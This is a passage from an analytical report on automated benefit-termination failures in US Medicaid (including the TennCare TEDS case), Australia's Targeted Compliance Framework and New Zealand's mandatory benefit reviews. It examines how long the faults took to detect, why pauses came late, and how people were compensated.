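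If a state could not quickly identify which members of a household had wrongly lost coverage because of the fault, CMS required it to reinstate the whole household. If a state chose to suspend renewals but could not tell which households the fault affected, it had to suspend all renewals. Some ineligible adults would therefore have received coverage, which CMS accepted in order to reverse wrongful denials faster.

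Reinstatement was also easier for families than recovering lost SNAP benefits, which can require households to prove their past eligibility. States had to backdate Medicaid coverage to the day it ended and could not ask for proof of eligibility for the gap. They also had to tell people how to get unpaid medical bills covered.

On 21 September, 22 days after the letter, CMS announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that 30 states had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. CMS had written to the 50 states, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, so more than half of the recipients had reported it. The 500,000 figure was preliminary and based on the states' own assessments. It counted people due to regain cover, so it does not show how many did or how soon.

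Maryland suspended procedural terminations in August and reinstated 5,153 children, according to *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023), an article on the news site Maryland Matters.

CMS could move this fast partly because states were receiving extra federal Medicaid money on condition that they followed the renewal rules. HFMA, an association of health-care finance professionals, reported that a state that did not comply could lose that money immediately. The fault was also easy to define. A state could test whether its system treated an eligible child correctly when a parent's form was missing, without estimating an overall error rate.

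Detection was slower. States were allowed to resume terminations on 1 April, so the first families could have lost cover almost five months before the letter. Continued benefits offered them little help, because a mother who had ignored a form knowing she was no longer eligible would have had to realise that her son still was, and appeal for him before the deadline.

### When the notices are wrong

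Tennessee's experience shows how misleading or misaddressed letters from an agency can undermine the right to appeal. In 2019, TennCare introduced TEDS, an automated system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS can decide cases without human involvement. Before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals a month, plus 200,000 checks prompted by new information such as a change in income.

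According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, TEDS made several kinds of mistake from the start. People can qualify for TennCare in dozens of ways, and some who used to receive SSI payments keep their Medicaid under special rules. TEDS did not reliably load the data that identified these former SSI recipients. Until 2020, staff had to search for the data by hand, and they did not always do so.

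TennCare also mixed up some families when it moved their records into its new system, TEDS. It merged DiJuana Davis's family with another because the two had the same case number in the old system. Letters to her then went to the wrong address, and when she did not reply, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. She found out three days later when she called TennCare, and a representative told her that she could only reapply, although she could still appeal.

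TennCare restored the family's cover in October and backdated it, but Davis had already missed an operation that TennCare had approved. By the time her cover was restored, she was pregnant and could not have the operation. She suffered serious complications that the court found it would have prevented. TennCare could not identify the other people it had put in the wrong household. It relied on them to appeal or reapply, although the same mistake could keep them from receiving the letter that told them to.

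TEDS assembled its letters from templates using if-then rules, and every letter contained the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." The court found this misleading because TEDS did not consistently consider all the categories of coverage. The sister of one disabled man read the sentence and believed that TennCare had considered the category he belonged to, but it had placed him in another one with a lower effective income limit.

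More than 179,000 people received a termination notice that cited 95 pages of regulations instead of the specific rule that applied to them. TennCare knew that federal law required a specific citation, but for over three years it prioritized other system changes. Another 5,238 people received a notice that offered a hearing only if they thought TennCare had made a factual mistake. TennCare changed this wording after a court hearing in 2022 but did not send those people a corrected notice.

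TennCare also did not say in its notices that people who sent in missing papers within 90 days of losing cover could have their case reconsidered and, if they were eligible, their cover backdated. A TennCare official said the agency left this out because people might then delay, but the court found that she had no basis for the concern.

Even a timely appeal did not always keep someone covered. TennCare's lawyers screened appeals and closed those that did not identify a factual mistake that would have changed the result. Carlissa Caudill, the woman with lung disease, received SSI, which should have qualified her automatically. She appealed her termination in time, and TennCare at first refused to continue her cover but then did so. It then asked her what mistake it had made, and when she did not answer, it closed the appeal and ended her cover. TennCare found its error two months later, after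 a legal aid organisation wrote to say that she received SSI.

Appeals are therefore unreliable both as a safeguard and as a way of detecting faults. Errors in address data suppress the appeals that would reveal them, and an agency that closes appeals for lack of detail may never learn why people were appealing. TennCare did respond to some of the cases it recognised as mistakes. In 2020, it began asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person had stopped receiving SSI before ending their cover on that basis.

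### What the Tennessee ruling changed

The plaintiffs sued in 2020 on behalf of people who had lost TennCare coverage since March 2019. Crenshaw (2022), in *A.M.C. et al v. Smith*, let the case proceed as a class action but denied a preliminary injunction, which could have restricted terminations before trial. The case went to trial in November 2023, and the court ruled in August 2024.

The court decided ten of the fifteen common issues at least partly in the plaintiffs' favour. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *AMC Case Explainer*, summarise the result as violations of the Constitution's due process clause, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The plaintiffs lost other claims, including that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people and that it failed to hold hearings within the required 90 days.

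The ruling did not itself restore anyone's cover. The plaintiffs had asked the court to reinstate every class member still without cover until TennCare had properly checked their eligibility, and to bar further terminations unless TennCare first considered every category. The court had postponed deciding whether the state could afford such an order. In September 2024, Crenshaw (2024) clarified that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal while the parties tried to agree on a remedy through mediation.

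The case had by then taken more than four years, while CMS had obtained a pause from 30 states in about three weeks. CMS was dealing with one fault that states could test for, and it could threaten their funding. The court had to hear evidence on fifteen issues and let the state contest each one. For much of the case, the pandemic suspension of terminations, an unrelated measure, was the main protection for TennCare members.

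Federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay benefits for past months, so the plaintiffs sought no damages. They asked instead that TennCare tell people who had lost coverage about a state procedure they might use to claim past benefits. That remedy would again depend on people receiving a letter and acting on it.

### The case for stopping payment first

All these safeguards keep payments going during a dispute. Federal health officials argued for the opposite in February 2026, when they announced a campaign against fraud in Medicaid and in Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. *CMS Announces Wide-Ranging Fraud Crackdown* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted to replace "pay and chase", in which the government pays claims and later tries to recover the improper ones. Data analysis and AI would instead identify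 suspicious payments before they go out.

CMS withheld $259.5 million in federal Medicaid funds from Minnesota, most of it linked to claims CMS considered unsupported or potentially fraudulent. Minnesota sued within a week. CMS also stopped enrolling new Medicare suppliers of certain medical equipment nationwide for six months. It says it had prevented about $1.5 billion in suspected fraudulent billing in that sector in 2025.

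There is a good case for stopping payments first when the recipient is a company. Suppose a supplier bills $500,000 a month for equipment it never delivers. If the government keeps paying during a three-month dispute, it pays out $1.5 million, and the owners can dissolve the company before the government recovers the money. An honest supplier may be able to borrow or draw on reserves until the government releases its payments. But a small home-care company that goes unpaid may have to stop visiting its patients, and honest new suppliers also have to wait out the enrolment freeze.

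Money paid to individuals who turn out to be ineligible is also hard to recover. The Supreme Court conceded this in *Goldberg*, because welfare recipients are poor. But their poverty also means they cannot wait for a payment. If a household receiving $200 a month in SNAP benefits turns out to be ineligible after three months, the state loses at most $600, while an eligible household that loses the same amount may go hungry or fall behind on its rent.

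Pausing terminations for a whole group can still be expensive. If Medicaid coverage costs a state and the federal government a combined $300 per person per month, a two-month pause that keeps 50,000 ineligible people enrolled makes them spend $30 million they do not owe. Pauses like the one CMS ordered in 2023 carry this kind of cost, which grows with every month a state takes to correct its system.

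Stopping an individual's payment before a hearing is easier to justify when the evidence suggests that no eligible person is relying on it. If the claimant has died or was invented by a criminal, stopping the payment deprives nobody of food or medical care. Under Medicaid rules, a state can shorten its notice to five days when it has facts that indicate probable fraud and has verified them where possible, and it need not give advance notice when it has confirmed a death. A mismatch between two databases is much weaker evidence, as the British tax authority found when it stopped child benefit based on travel records.

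Officials can also check a suspicious claim without withholding anything from the patient. CMS invited comments on ideas that included contacting patients before paying a suspicious claim, presumably to ask whether they had received the service.

### Checks for Medicaid work requirements

States must start running a new kind of automated check by January 2027, unless the federal government gives them more time. Under the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, many adults under 65 who qualify for Medicaid through its expansion to people on low incomes must show 80 hours a month of work, training or similar activity, unless they are exempt. The law also makes states renew these adults' cover every six months instead of every twelve, so any fault in a renewal system will have twice as many chances to affect each person.

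The law requires states to use the data they already have, where possible, before asking for proof. If a state cannot confirm that someone has met the requirement, it must send them a notice and give them 30 days to show that they complied or are exempt. Someone who already has Medicaid keeps it during those 30 days, but a new applicant does not receive it while waiting. Before ending anyone's cover, the state must check whether they qualify on another basis, give written notice and offer a hearing. The usual rules on continued benefits then apply to people who appeal in time.

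These safeguards depend on processes that failed in Tennessee and in the 2023 renewals. A state that uses a system like TEDS to check for other grounds of eligibility may miss some. Wage records may not include a self-employed cleaner's hours, so she would have to prove them herself, and she would lose her coverage if the notice went to an old address. Coverage stops by default when the state cannot confirm a person's work and the person does not respond.

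The law does not set a threshold, such as a share of unanswered notices or successful appeals, at which a state must halt terminations and look for a fault. A state could adopt one itself. It could also delay terminations for the first few months while staff phone a sample of the people who did not reply, to find out how many were working or exempt.

If a state did not act on a fault, CMS would have less leverage than it had in 2023, because the extra funding it threatened to withdraw ended that year. It can still withhold ordinary Medicaid funds from a state that breaks the rules, but it generally has to offer the state a hearing first.

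## Australia: unlawful benefit cancellations and a pause that took ten months

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australian authorities unlawfully cancelled the unemployment benefits of 964 people. An official looked at every case, but the law had changed to require officials to choose whether to cancel, and they and their computer system kept cancelling benefits without that choice. Outside lawyers warned the department in charge in September 2023, but it did not pause these cancellations until July 2024. The department took another year to pause the system's other penalties, which included cancellations under a different rule. By one estimate, the authorities had unlawfully cancelled about 310,000 payments under that rule.

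### Demerits, zones and cancellation

Australians on unemployment benefit usually have to meet "mutual obligations", such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to meet these obligations without a good reason.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes who runs it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and for the computer system. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on penalties. Outside organisations called providers, which the government pays to help people find work, set most people's obligations and record their failures. The penalties build up in stages:

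1. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. If someone misses a requirement and the provider does not accept their reason, the provider records a demerit and the person moves to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the requirements suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone it finds unable to meet the requirements returns to the Green Zone with no demerits.
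3. Anyone it finds able to meet them enters the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'.
4. After a third failure, Services Australia cancels the payment. The person receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

A person leaves the Penalty Zone after meeting every requirement for three months.

A failure can also lead to a payment suspension, which ends with full back pay once the person gets in touch and does what the provider asks. Suspensions are far more common than penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people in 2023–24, and that 6,895 of those people also received a financial penalty.

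Few recipients have savings to fall back on. In August 2025, the standard payment was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, depending on a person's circumstances. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said that officials "must" impose the penalty when someone in the Penalty Zone had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. From 8 April 2022, the section said "may" instead. The government's explanatory memorandum said officials should be able to withhold a penalty that would have no practical effect or was not the right response. It gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment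 but turns up later the same day.

After the change, an official who found no reasonable excuse still had to decide whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. Suppose a woman oversleeps, misses a 9 a.m. appointment and arrives at 2 p.m. Oversleeping may not be a reasonable excuse, but the official could well decide that losing four weeks' income is too harsh.

Officials continued to ask only whether there was an excuse and never reached the second question. When they recorded that there was no excuse, the computer cancelled the payment immediately, so having a person in the process did not help. The Ombudsman found that the software constrained the officials, and also that they had not considered the second question themselves.

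The amendment went wrong while DEWR was preparing it. Its policy staff believed the new wording would only make the law match existing practice, and they assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what they had asked for. DEWR later told the Ombudsman nobody had designed the new wording to support automated decisions.

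Services Australia nearly caught the mistake. In April 2021, its staff asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean and called a discussion "critically important". DEWR replied that it did not want to change any process. The two agencies met, and Services Australia raised no further concerns before the bill went to Parliament a month later.

### Checks that shared one assumption

Both agencies had quality checks, but all of them relied on the belief that the amendment had changed nothing. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, the written instructions for how the system should behave. It had not updated those rules, so software that cancelled payments automatically would have passed. DEWR's reviews of individual cases mainly checked whether the facts supported the decisions.

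Services Australia had a quality check meant to find decisions that legislation did not support. The Ombudsman thought this check was unlikely to have caught the cancellations because staff assumed the automation was lawful. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure, since the same assumption undermined both the decisions and the check on them. Extra reviewers would not have helped unless one of them had compared the software with the text of the Act. Outside lawyers eventually noticed the problem while advising DEWR on another matter.

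The people affected could not have noticed it either, because nothing in Services Australia's standard cancellation letter indicated that an official was supposed to consider whether to cancel at all. The letter said that the person had no reasonable excuse, without explaining why, and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end.

The agencies had signs of other problems. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the person. The most common reasons for rejection were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement. DEWR's reviews of failures at earlier stages removed nearly one in five of those examined. The Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used these figures.

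A trip threshold based on rejected failures could have stopped the penalties while DEWR looked into its providers. It would probably not have revealed the legal fault, because it measures mistakes about excuses, and officials could judge every excuse correctly and still cancel payments unlawfully.

Parliament had tried to guard against such faults. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary who heads DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023. After a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, DEWR postponed them to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions.

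The Act set no deadline, but the Ombudsman did not accept a delay of more than three years. DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. The Ombudsman believed the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of unlawful cancellations because they included quality checks on the design of automated processes. Whether they would have done so depends on what the checks compared the software with, and DEWR already had checks that used the wrong standard.

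The framework was still missing in August 2026. That month the department's Secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that a draft would soon be open for four weeks of public comment.

### Ten months from the warning to the pause

The Ombudsman's two reports give the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | "Must" becomes "may" |
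| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for legal advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses the cancellations, without announcing it |
| September 2024 | DEWR receives the final advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee how many people may be affected |
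| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting them |

The detection delay was about 17 months and the pause delay almost ten. If the 985 unlawful cancellations (some people had more than one) were spread evenly over the period, DEWR made about 36 a month. On that assumption, about 360 came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

The Ombudsman was not sure that DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. But by March 2024 the draft advice had made that risk almost certain, and the Ombudsman concluded that DEWR should have acted then. By carrying on, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself.

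DEWR accepted all the recommendations. It acknowledged that responsibility for checking the framework was split across its legal, policy and operational teams and did not match the system's complexity. It set up a programme with senior oversight to check that decisions under the framework were lawful.

DEWR began its pause two months before the final legal advice arrived, so it cannot have considered certainty essential. A department can still have good reasons to wait for advice. A Secretary who stops applying an Act because of a lawyer's provisional view may be obstructing what Parliament intended. The law here was also unsettled. According to the Ombudsman's own guidance, Australian courts have not clearly decided whether an official must exercise every discretion in person.

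The change from "must" to "may" also made it easier to pause cancellations. A pause would previously have meant ignoring the law. The new wording let officials leave a payment in place in each case, and made cancelling it lawful only if an official had considered the decision first.

A pause would also have been cheap. DEWR later compensated people at an average of about $1,445 each. At that rate, with 36 cancellations a month, leaving the payments alone would have cost the government about $52,000 a month, in a programme that cost about $1.256 billion in 2024–25. Penalties are also meant to deter others, and a pause could weaken that effect, but only if people hear about it.

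### A pause that covered one power

DEWR's July 2024 pause covered only cancellations after a third failure in the Penalty Zone. Section 42AF(2) also lets officials withhold one or two weeks' payments for the earlier failures, and the 2022 amendment had made this penalty optional too. DEWR kept imposing it for another eight months.

DEWR paused the framework's other powers one by one as it found more problems. Its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* and *Payment suspension and cancellation decisions for work refusal failures* show which powers it had restarted by the end of October 2026.

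| Power | Section | Paused | After 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling after a third failure in the Penalty Zone | 42AF(2)(d) | 4 July 2024 | Still paused |
| Cancelling when a suspended person has not reconnected within four weeks | 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Running again |
| Cancelling when someone loses a job through their own behaviour | 42AH | 5 March 2025 | Still paused |
| Withholding one or two weeks' payment in the Penalty Zone | 42AF(2)(c) | 6 March 2025 | Still paused |
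| Suspending or cancelling when someone refuses a job | 42AG | 5 July 2025 | Suspensions running again, cancellations still paused |

When DEWR disclosed the March 2025 pauses, ACOSS said the new failures affected more than 10,000 people, over ten times as many as the public had known about. It called for the whole framework to be removed.

DEWR had some reason to pause the powers separately, because each has its own legal test and the evidence against one did not prove a fault in another. But they all ran on the same software, in which DEWR's staff had repeatedly found errors since April 2020. The first two errors kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 job seekers. Fixing them created a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth, dating from 2018, moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing them.

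The consulting firm Deloitte examined the system from December 2024 to June 2025. According to its *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it studied the legislation and the software and interviewed DEWR's technical, policy and assurance staff. By the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law, and Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

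DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that a corrected version replaced Deloitte's statement in September 2025, after Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. The errors are embarrassing for Deloitte, but the Ombudsman had reached similar conclusions by investigating the agencies directly.

If a system is this unreliable, waiting for evidence against each power before pausing it leaves people exposed to undiscovered faults. In July 2024, DEWR could instead have paused every power to reduce or cancel payments and restarted each one once it had passed a check.

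The Ombudsman found that 45 more people received automated cancellations under section 42AM after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations. The first report does not make clear whether this was before or after 24 September 2024, when DEWR paused cancellations under that section too. But the 45 can hardly be everyone whose payment DEWR cancelled under section 42AM in the 12 weeks between the Secretary's decision and that date. In a joint statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026), *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, welfare and legal groups put the total at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. At that rate, about 18,000 people would have lost their payments in those 12 weeks.

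In December 2025, the Ombudsman reported that DEWR was still holding back the Penalty Zone cancellations by hand. This pause is not fail-safe, because a payment can stop if staff miss a case. The immediate tasks listed in DEWR's October 2025 *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* include better checks that the pauses are working.

The agencies also kept threatening people with a penalty they had stopped imposing. On 7 February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia wrote to a job seeker that the next failure might lead to cancellation. DEWR did not update its guidelines for providers until June 2025. Someone who received such a letter could have gone to an appointment while ill, or given up paid work to attend, for fear of losing four weeks' income.

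### Suspensions that carried on

DEWR never paused ordinary payment suspensions for missed obligations. ACOSS (2025) said these suspensions affected nearly 240,000 people every three months, and it had asked successive ministers to end them.

This limited what the other pauses could do. If someone missed an appointment and did not reconnect, DEWR could no longer cancel the payment after four weeks, but it could leave the payment suspended, so the person still had no money coming in. The pause did spare them a new application, and they could still receive their back pay by getting in touch.

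The system suspended payments immediately for people in the Penalty Zone, while people in the other zones had five business days to give a reason or make contact before their payment stopped. Immediate suspension is the opposite of the American rule, which keeps welfare payments going until a hearing.

The Ombudsman called the immediate suspensions unfair. Services Australia later rejected 27% of the reported failures in that zone, which suggests that many people went without money despite having a good excuse. People who cannot pay for food or a phone also struggle to argue their case. The Ombudsman recommended a review of the automatic process, ideally so that everyone gets the same five days.

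Services Australia marked this recommendation "not accepted", saying that DEWR was responsible for the policy. It added that the provider, not Services Australia, assesses a person's reason when a suspension is to be lifted. Responsibilities are split in this way, but that does little to help a job seeker whose payment Services Australia has stopped under DEWR's policy because of a provider's report.

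### Compensation for the 964

First Nations people made up 46% of the 964 people whose payments DEWR and Services Australia had unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16% of the people using provider services. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading and language.

DEWR reviewed all 985 decisions rather than simply reversing them. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had decided their case lawfully. It set this limit because it was paying through a government scheme for losses caused by defective administration, which requires officials to establish what each person lost.

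DEWR recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records. It invited the other 361 to send more information, and 54 did. It then recommended payment for 37 of those 54, and for another 11 people after rechecking its records. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended $936,124.80 for 651 people and paid $872,963.80 to 604 of them. It had not offered compensation to the remaining 313.

Only 15% of the people DEWR asked for information replied, but more than two-thirds of those who did were successful. People with strong cases were probably more likely to reply, so the success rate among the others would have been lower. Even so, some of the people who did not answer DEWR's letter very likely missed out on money as a result.

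The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the mistake, yet job seekers had to find evidence about events up to three years old. DEWR's first letter did not say when or why the cancellation happened. The letter announcing a successful outcome did not state the amount, which came separately from Services Australia. Anyone with further losses, such as interest on a loan taken out to cover the rent, had to make another claim, and nobody had done so by 1 December 2025.

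DEWR was right that some people would have lost their payment anyway. An official acting lawfully might have cancelled the benefit of someone who had ignored every appointment for months. But nobody can now know what an official would have decided in 2022, and DEWR made the people whose payments had stopped bear that uncertainty. Compensating the other 313 people at the average amount it had already paid would have cost about $450,000. In the American Medicaid case, by contrast, the regulator had states restore cover to whole households when the states could not tell who had wrongly lost it.

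### Payments cancelled too early

Section 42AM gives a suspended person four weeks to reconnect, starting when they receive notice of what they have to do. The system wrongly started counting earlier, when it notified the person of the original failure. The Ombudsman says this shortened the period by two days. If a person received notice of a failure on 1 March and of the reconnection requirement on 3 March, the system should not have cancelled the payment before 31 March, but it could cancel it on 29 March.

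DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the fault to December 2020, when the department first gave people a short period to resolve a failure before suspending their payments. DEWR found the fault almost four years later, in September 2024, while making other changes to the system, and paused these cancellations that same month. The fault was a wrong date, which is easier to prove than a misreading of a discretionary power, and DEWR had already dealt with the first case.

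Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) cites an analysis by Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, that found about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024. DEWR had earlier admitted to 9,510, according to trendswhat's *Centrelink’s 300,000-Cancellation Problem Is Bigger Than a Glitch*, a second-hand account of a June 2026 Guardian Australia report.

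An unlawful cancellation does not always deny people money they are owed, because some stop answering after finding a job that ends their entitlement. DEWR argued in October 2025 that a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported being employed three months later, and that it had contacted people up to four times before cancelling their benefits.

That figure is inconclusive because a man who loses his benefit in March and starts work in late May counts as employed three months later, although he had no income for most of that time. A more relevant estimate comes from DEWR, which, according to trendswhat, told the Guardian that 55% to 70% of these people may have lost their entitlement because their new earnings were too high. If that is right, between 93,000 and 140,000 of the 310,000 did not drop out for that reason. Economic Justice Australia believed that about 20% of those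 affected, or 62,000 people, could be owed something.

People who would have reconnected on one of the two missing days clearly lost money. Others may have a claim because they never received a proper notice. DEWR says it has since changed the system to send reconnection notices "as intended", which suggests the system had not always done so.

DEWR invites people to claim compensation if it caused them to lose their payment between 7 December 2020 and 31 December 2025. The end date is 15 months after the pause began, and DEWR does not explain on its page why it chose that date. The date may only be a precaution, but it leaves open whether more cancellations got through than the 45 the Ombudsman counted.

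Since October 2026, the department has been using its own data to identify the people most likely to qualify and sending them invitations in batches. Duggan said the process took account of the Ombudsman's criticism, but it still depends on people answering a letter. If 62,000 people are owed money and they reply at the same rate as the 361 people DEWR wrote to in the earlier review, about 9,300 will claim.

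### Turning the cancellations back on

In June 2026, AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* reported that Duggan had told a Senate committee the system would take a long time to fix. In August, he announced that DEWR would restart it in stages, and only once he was satisfied that each part was lawful. Cancellations for not reconnecting and suspensions for refusing a job resumed on 26 October 2026.

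By then, the reconnection rule had been out of use for 25 months. DEWR had corrected the date calculation and rewritten the notices, which now explain what the person has to do, by when, and how to ask for a review. A safety engineer would expect repairs like these before a reset. The penalties under section 42AF(2) need more than a software repair, because an official has to consider each case. DEWR expects to restart them in early 2027, with people making the key decisions where the law requires it.

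The Antipoverty Centre's statement came from organisations in the group that DEWR consults about the framework. They objected that DEWR had not answered their questions about unfair and unlawful decisions. They also doubted that DEWR and Services Australia had enough staff to answer the extra phone calls. Staffing matters to the new safeguards because someone whose payment is suspended can lose it if they have to reconnect by phone and nobody answers.

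Duggan argues that DEWR has to administer the law Parliament passed, which still provides for cancellation. A department cannot permanently suspend a statutory power because it finds the power hard to use correctly. But his August statement set conditions only for restarting the cancellations. It gave no threshold for stopping them again, such as a number of successful reviews or a share of errors in a sample. If cancellations return to 80,000 a year and a new fault takes 17 months to discover, as the one in section 42AF(2) did, about 113,000 people will have lost their payments by then.

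## New Zealand: payments that stopped when paperwork was not processed in time

Under a new law, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) suspended payments in 2026 to thousands of people who had returned a form on time, because staff had not yet processed the form. Under the same law, it stopped the Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal payment towards power bills, to more than 16,000 pensioners and veterans who should have kept it. A staff member asked about the winter payments two days after they began, but senior leaders did not learn of the full problem for another 15 weeks.

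### A form every 52 weeks

MSD could previously review benefits but did not have to do so at fixed times. Since 2 March 2026, the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) has required it to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. These include the Supported Living Payment, a main benefit for people with a serious health condition or disability, and two supplementary payments, the Accommodation Supplement and the Disability Allowance. The reviews cover about 330,000 people a year.

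MSD's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), a disclosure statement that accompanied the bill, explains which parts the computer handles:

1. The computer sends the person the details that MSD holds and asks them to confirm or correct them. The Act requires at least 20 working days' notice.
2. If the person confirms that nothing has changed, the computer continues the payment.
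3. If the person reports a change, a member of staff works out the new payment.
4. If the person does not respond by the due date, the computer suspends the payment. After eight more weeks it cancels most benefits, and the person has to apply again.

The government expected its automation package, including these reviews, to save NZ$158 million over five years after costs, mainly because MSD would find people who were entitled to less or nothing.

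The payment stops by default unless the person responds, but no similar default stops the automation if MSD falls behind. The Act requires a suspension only when someone fails to supply information, but MSD also suspended people who had supplied it. In August 2026, MSD told the broadcaster RNZ, whose report the Otago Daily Times carried, that some responses "were not fully processed before their expiry date".

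MSD's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) suggests how this could happen. When someone reports a change, the staff member who handles it also resets the review date. If nobody had handled the form by the review date, the old date presumably stayed in the system, and the payment stopped as if the person had never replied.

The Act also leaves very little time for processing, because the person's answer and MSD's review have the same deadline. Someone who returns a form the day before the deadline is on time, but MSD then has one day to assess it.

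According to the Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*, 84-year-old Tom Evison handed in his papers on 21 July, a week before his 28 July deadline. MSD stopped his Disability Allowance and winter payment on the 28th because of processing delays. His fortnightly payment was about $200 short, which he described as a week's groceries. MSD repaid him the following week.

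### How the backlog grew

MSD had expected about a third of the people who responded to report a change, but around 80% did. If all 330,000 people respond, staff will have 264,000 forms to handle a year instead of about 110,000. People also used paper more than MSD had planned for. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a Māori news service's account of the ministry's later review, reports that only about 46% of forms arrived online.

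Some of this was foreseeable. The impact statement noted that most pensioners with a Disability Allowance or Accommodation Supplement had never had these payments reviewed, so many of their details were likely to be out of date. MSD had also considered manual reviews, but warned that staff might be unable to complete them on time. The automated reviews had much the same problem, because staff still had to handle four in five forms. The panel that checked the impact statement noted that it lacked data on how many staff a manual process would need.

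MSD's computer automatically sends a reminder seven days before the due date, warning people that their payments will stop. Someone who gets this reminder while their form is waiting in the backlog has good reason to call the ministry. The Otago Daily Times quotes the review's finding that automatic emails about suspensions led more people to contact MSD when its staff were already overloaded, which increased the number of people affected by delays and the scale of the impacts.

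Suppose an office receives 1,000 forms a week and can process 800. After four weeks, 800 forms are waiting. If half of the people who sent them phone after getting a warning, and four calls take as long as one form, the 400 calls use up the time needed for 100 forms. The office then processes 700 forms a week, so the backlog grows by 300 instead of 200, and more people receive warnings about forms they have already returned.

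A system update also disrupted the emails that tell people they have a new letter in their online account. As a result, some people did not know a letter was waiting, and more people contacted MSD directly.

MSD could have broken this loop by logging each form when it arrived and sending the person a receipt instead of a warning. The log entry could also have blocked the automatic suspension, and the Act would have allowed payments to continue because the person had supplied the information.

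Pausing the reviews themselves would have been harder, since the Act sets the 52-week limit. It excuses MSD from completing a review if an automated system it uses for reviews breaks down in the 20 working days before the deadline, but does not mention staff shortages. The government can add exceptions by regulation. *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Regulations 2025*, a 2025 cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister for Social Development and Employment, lists the exceptions the government chose, such as a hospital stay of more than 13 weeks or a local state of emergency. The government might have been able to add one for people caught in the backlog without going back to Parliament.

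### Winter payments that the law required MSD to stop

The winter payments stopped because of a gap in the Act. When someone fails to respond, MSD must suspend all their benefits except those listed as exempt. The list includes New Zealand Superannuation (the ordinary state pension) and the Veteran's Pension, but not the Winter Energy Payment. A pensioner who did not return a form about her Disability Allowance therefore kept her pension but lost both the allowance and the winter payment. The winter payment is not means-tested for superannuitants, so her answers could not have affected her right to it on financial grounds.

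MSD had assumed that pensioners' winter payments would not be affected, so nobody asked for an exemption. Parliament passed the bill under urgency, skipping the usual select committee process, where a small group of MPs examines a bill and hears from the public. The opposition Labour Party blamed the rush. Social Development Minister Louise Upston replied, in the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*, that the omission dated from much earlier in the policy work and that the review had not found that a select committee would have caught it. Outsiders would have had to notice something missing from a list, and advocates for older people had little chance to do so because MSD held no external consultation on the bill.

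MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments*, published on 10 September 2026, gives the number of people affected. The totals and highest sums come from press accounts of the review.

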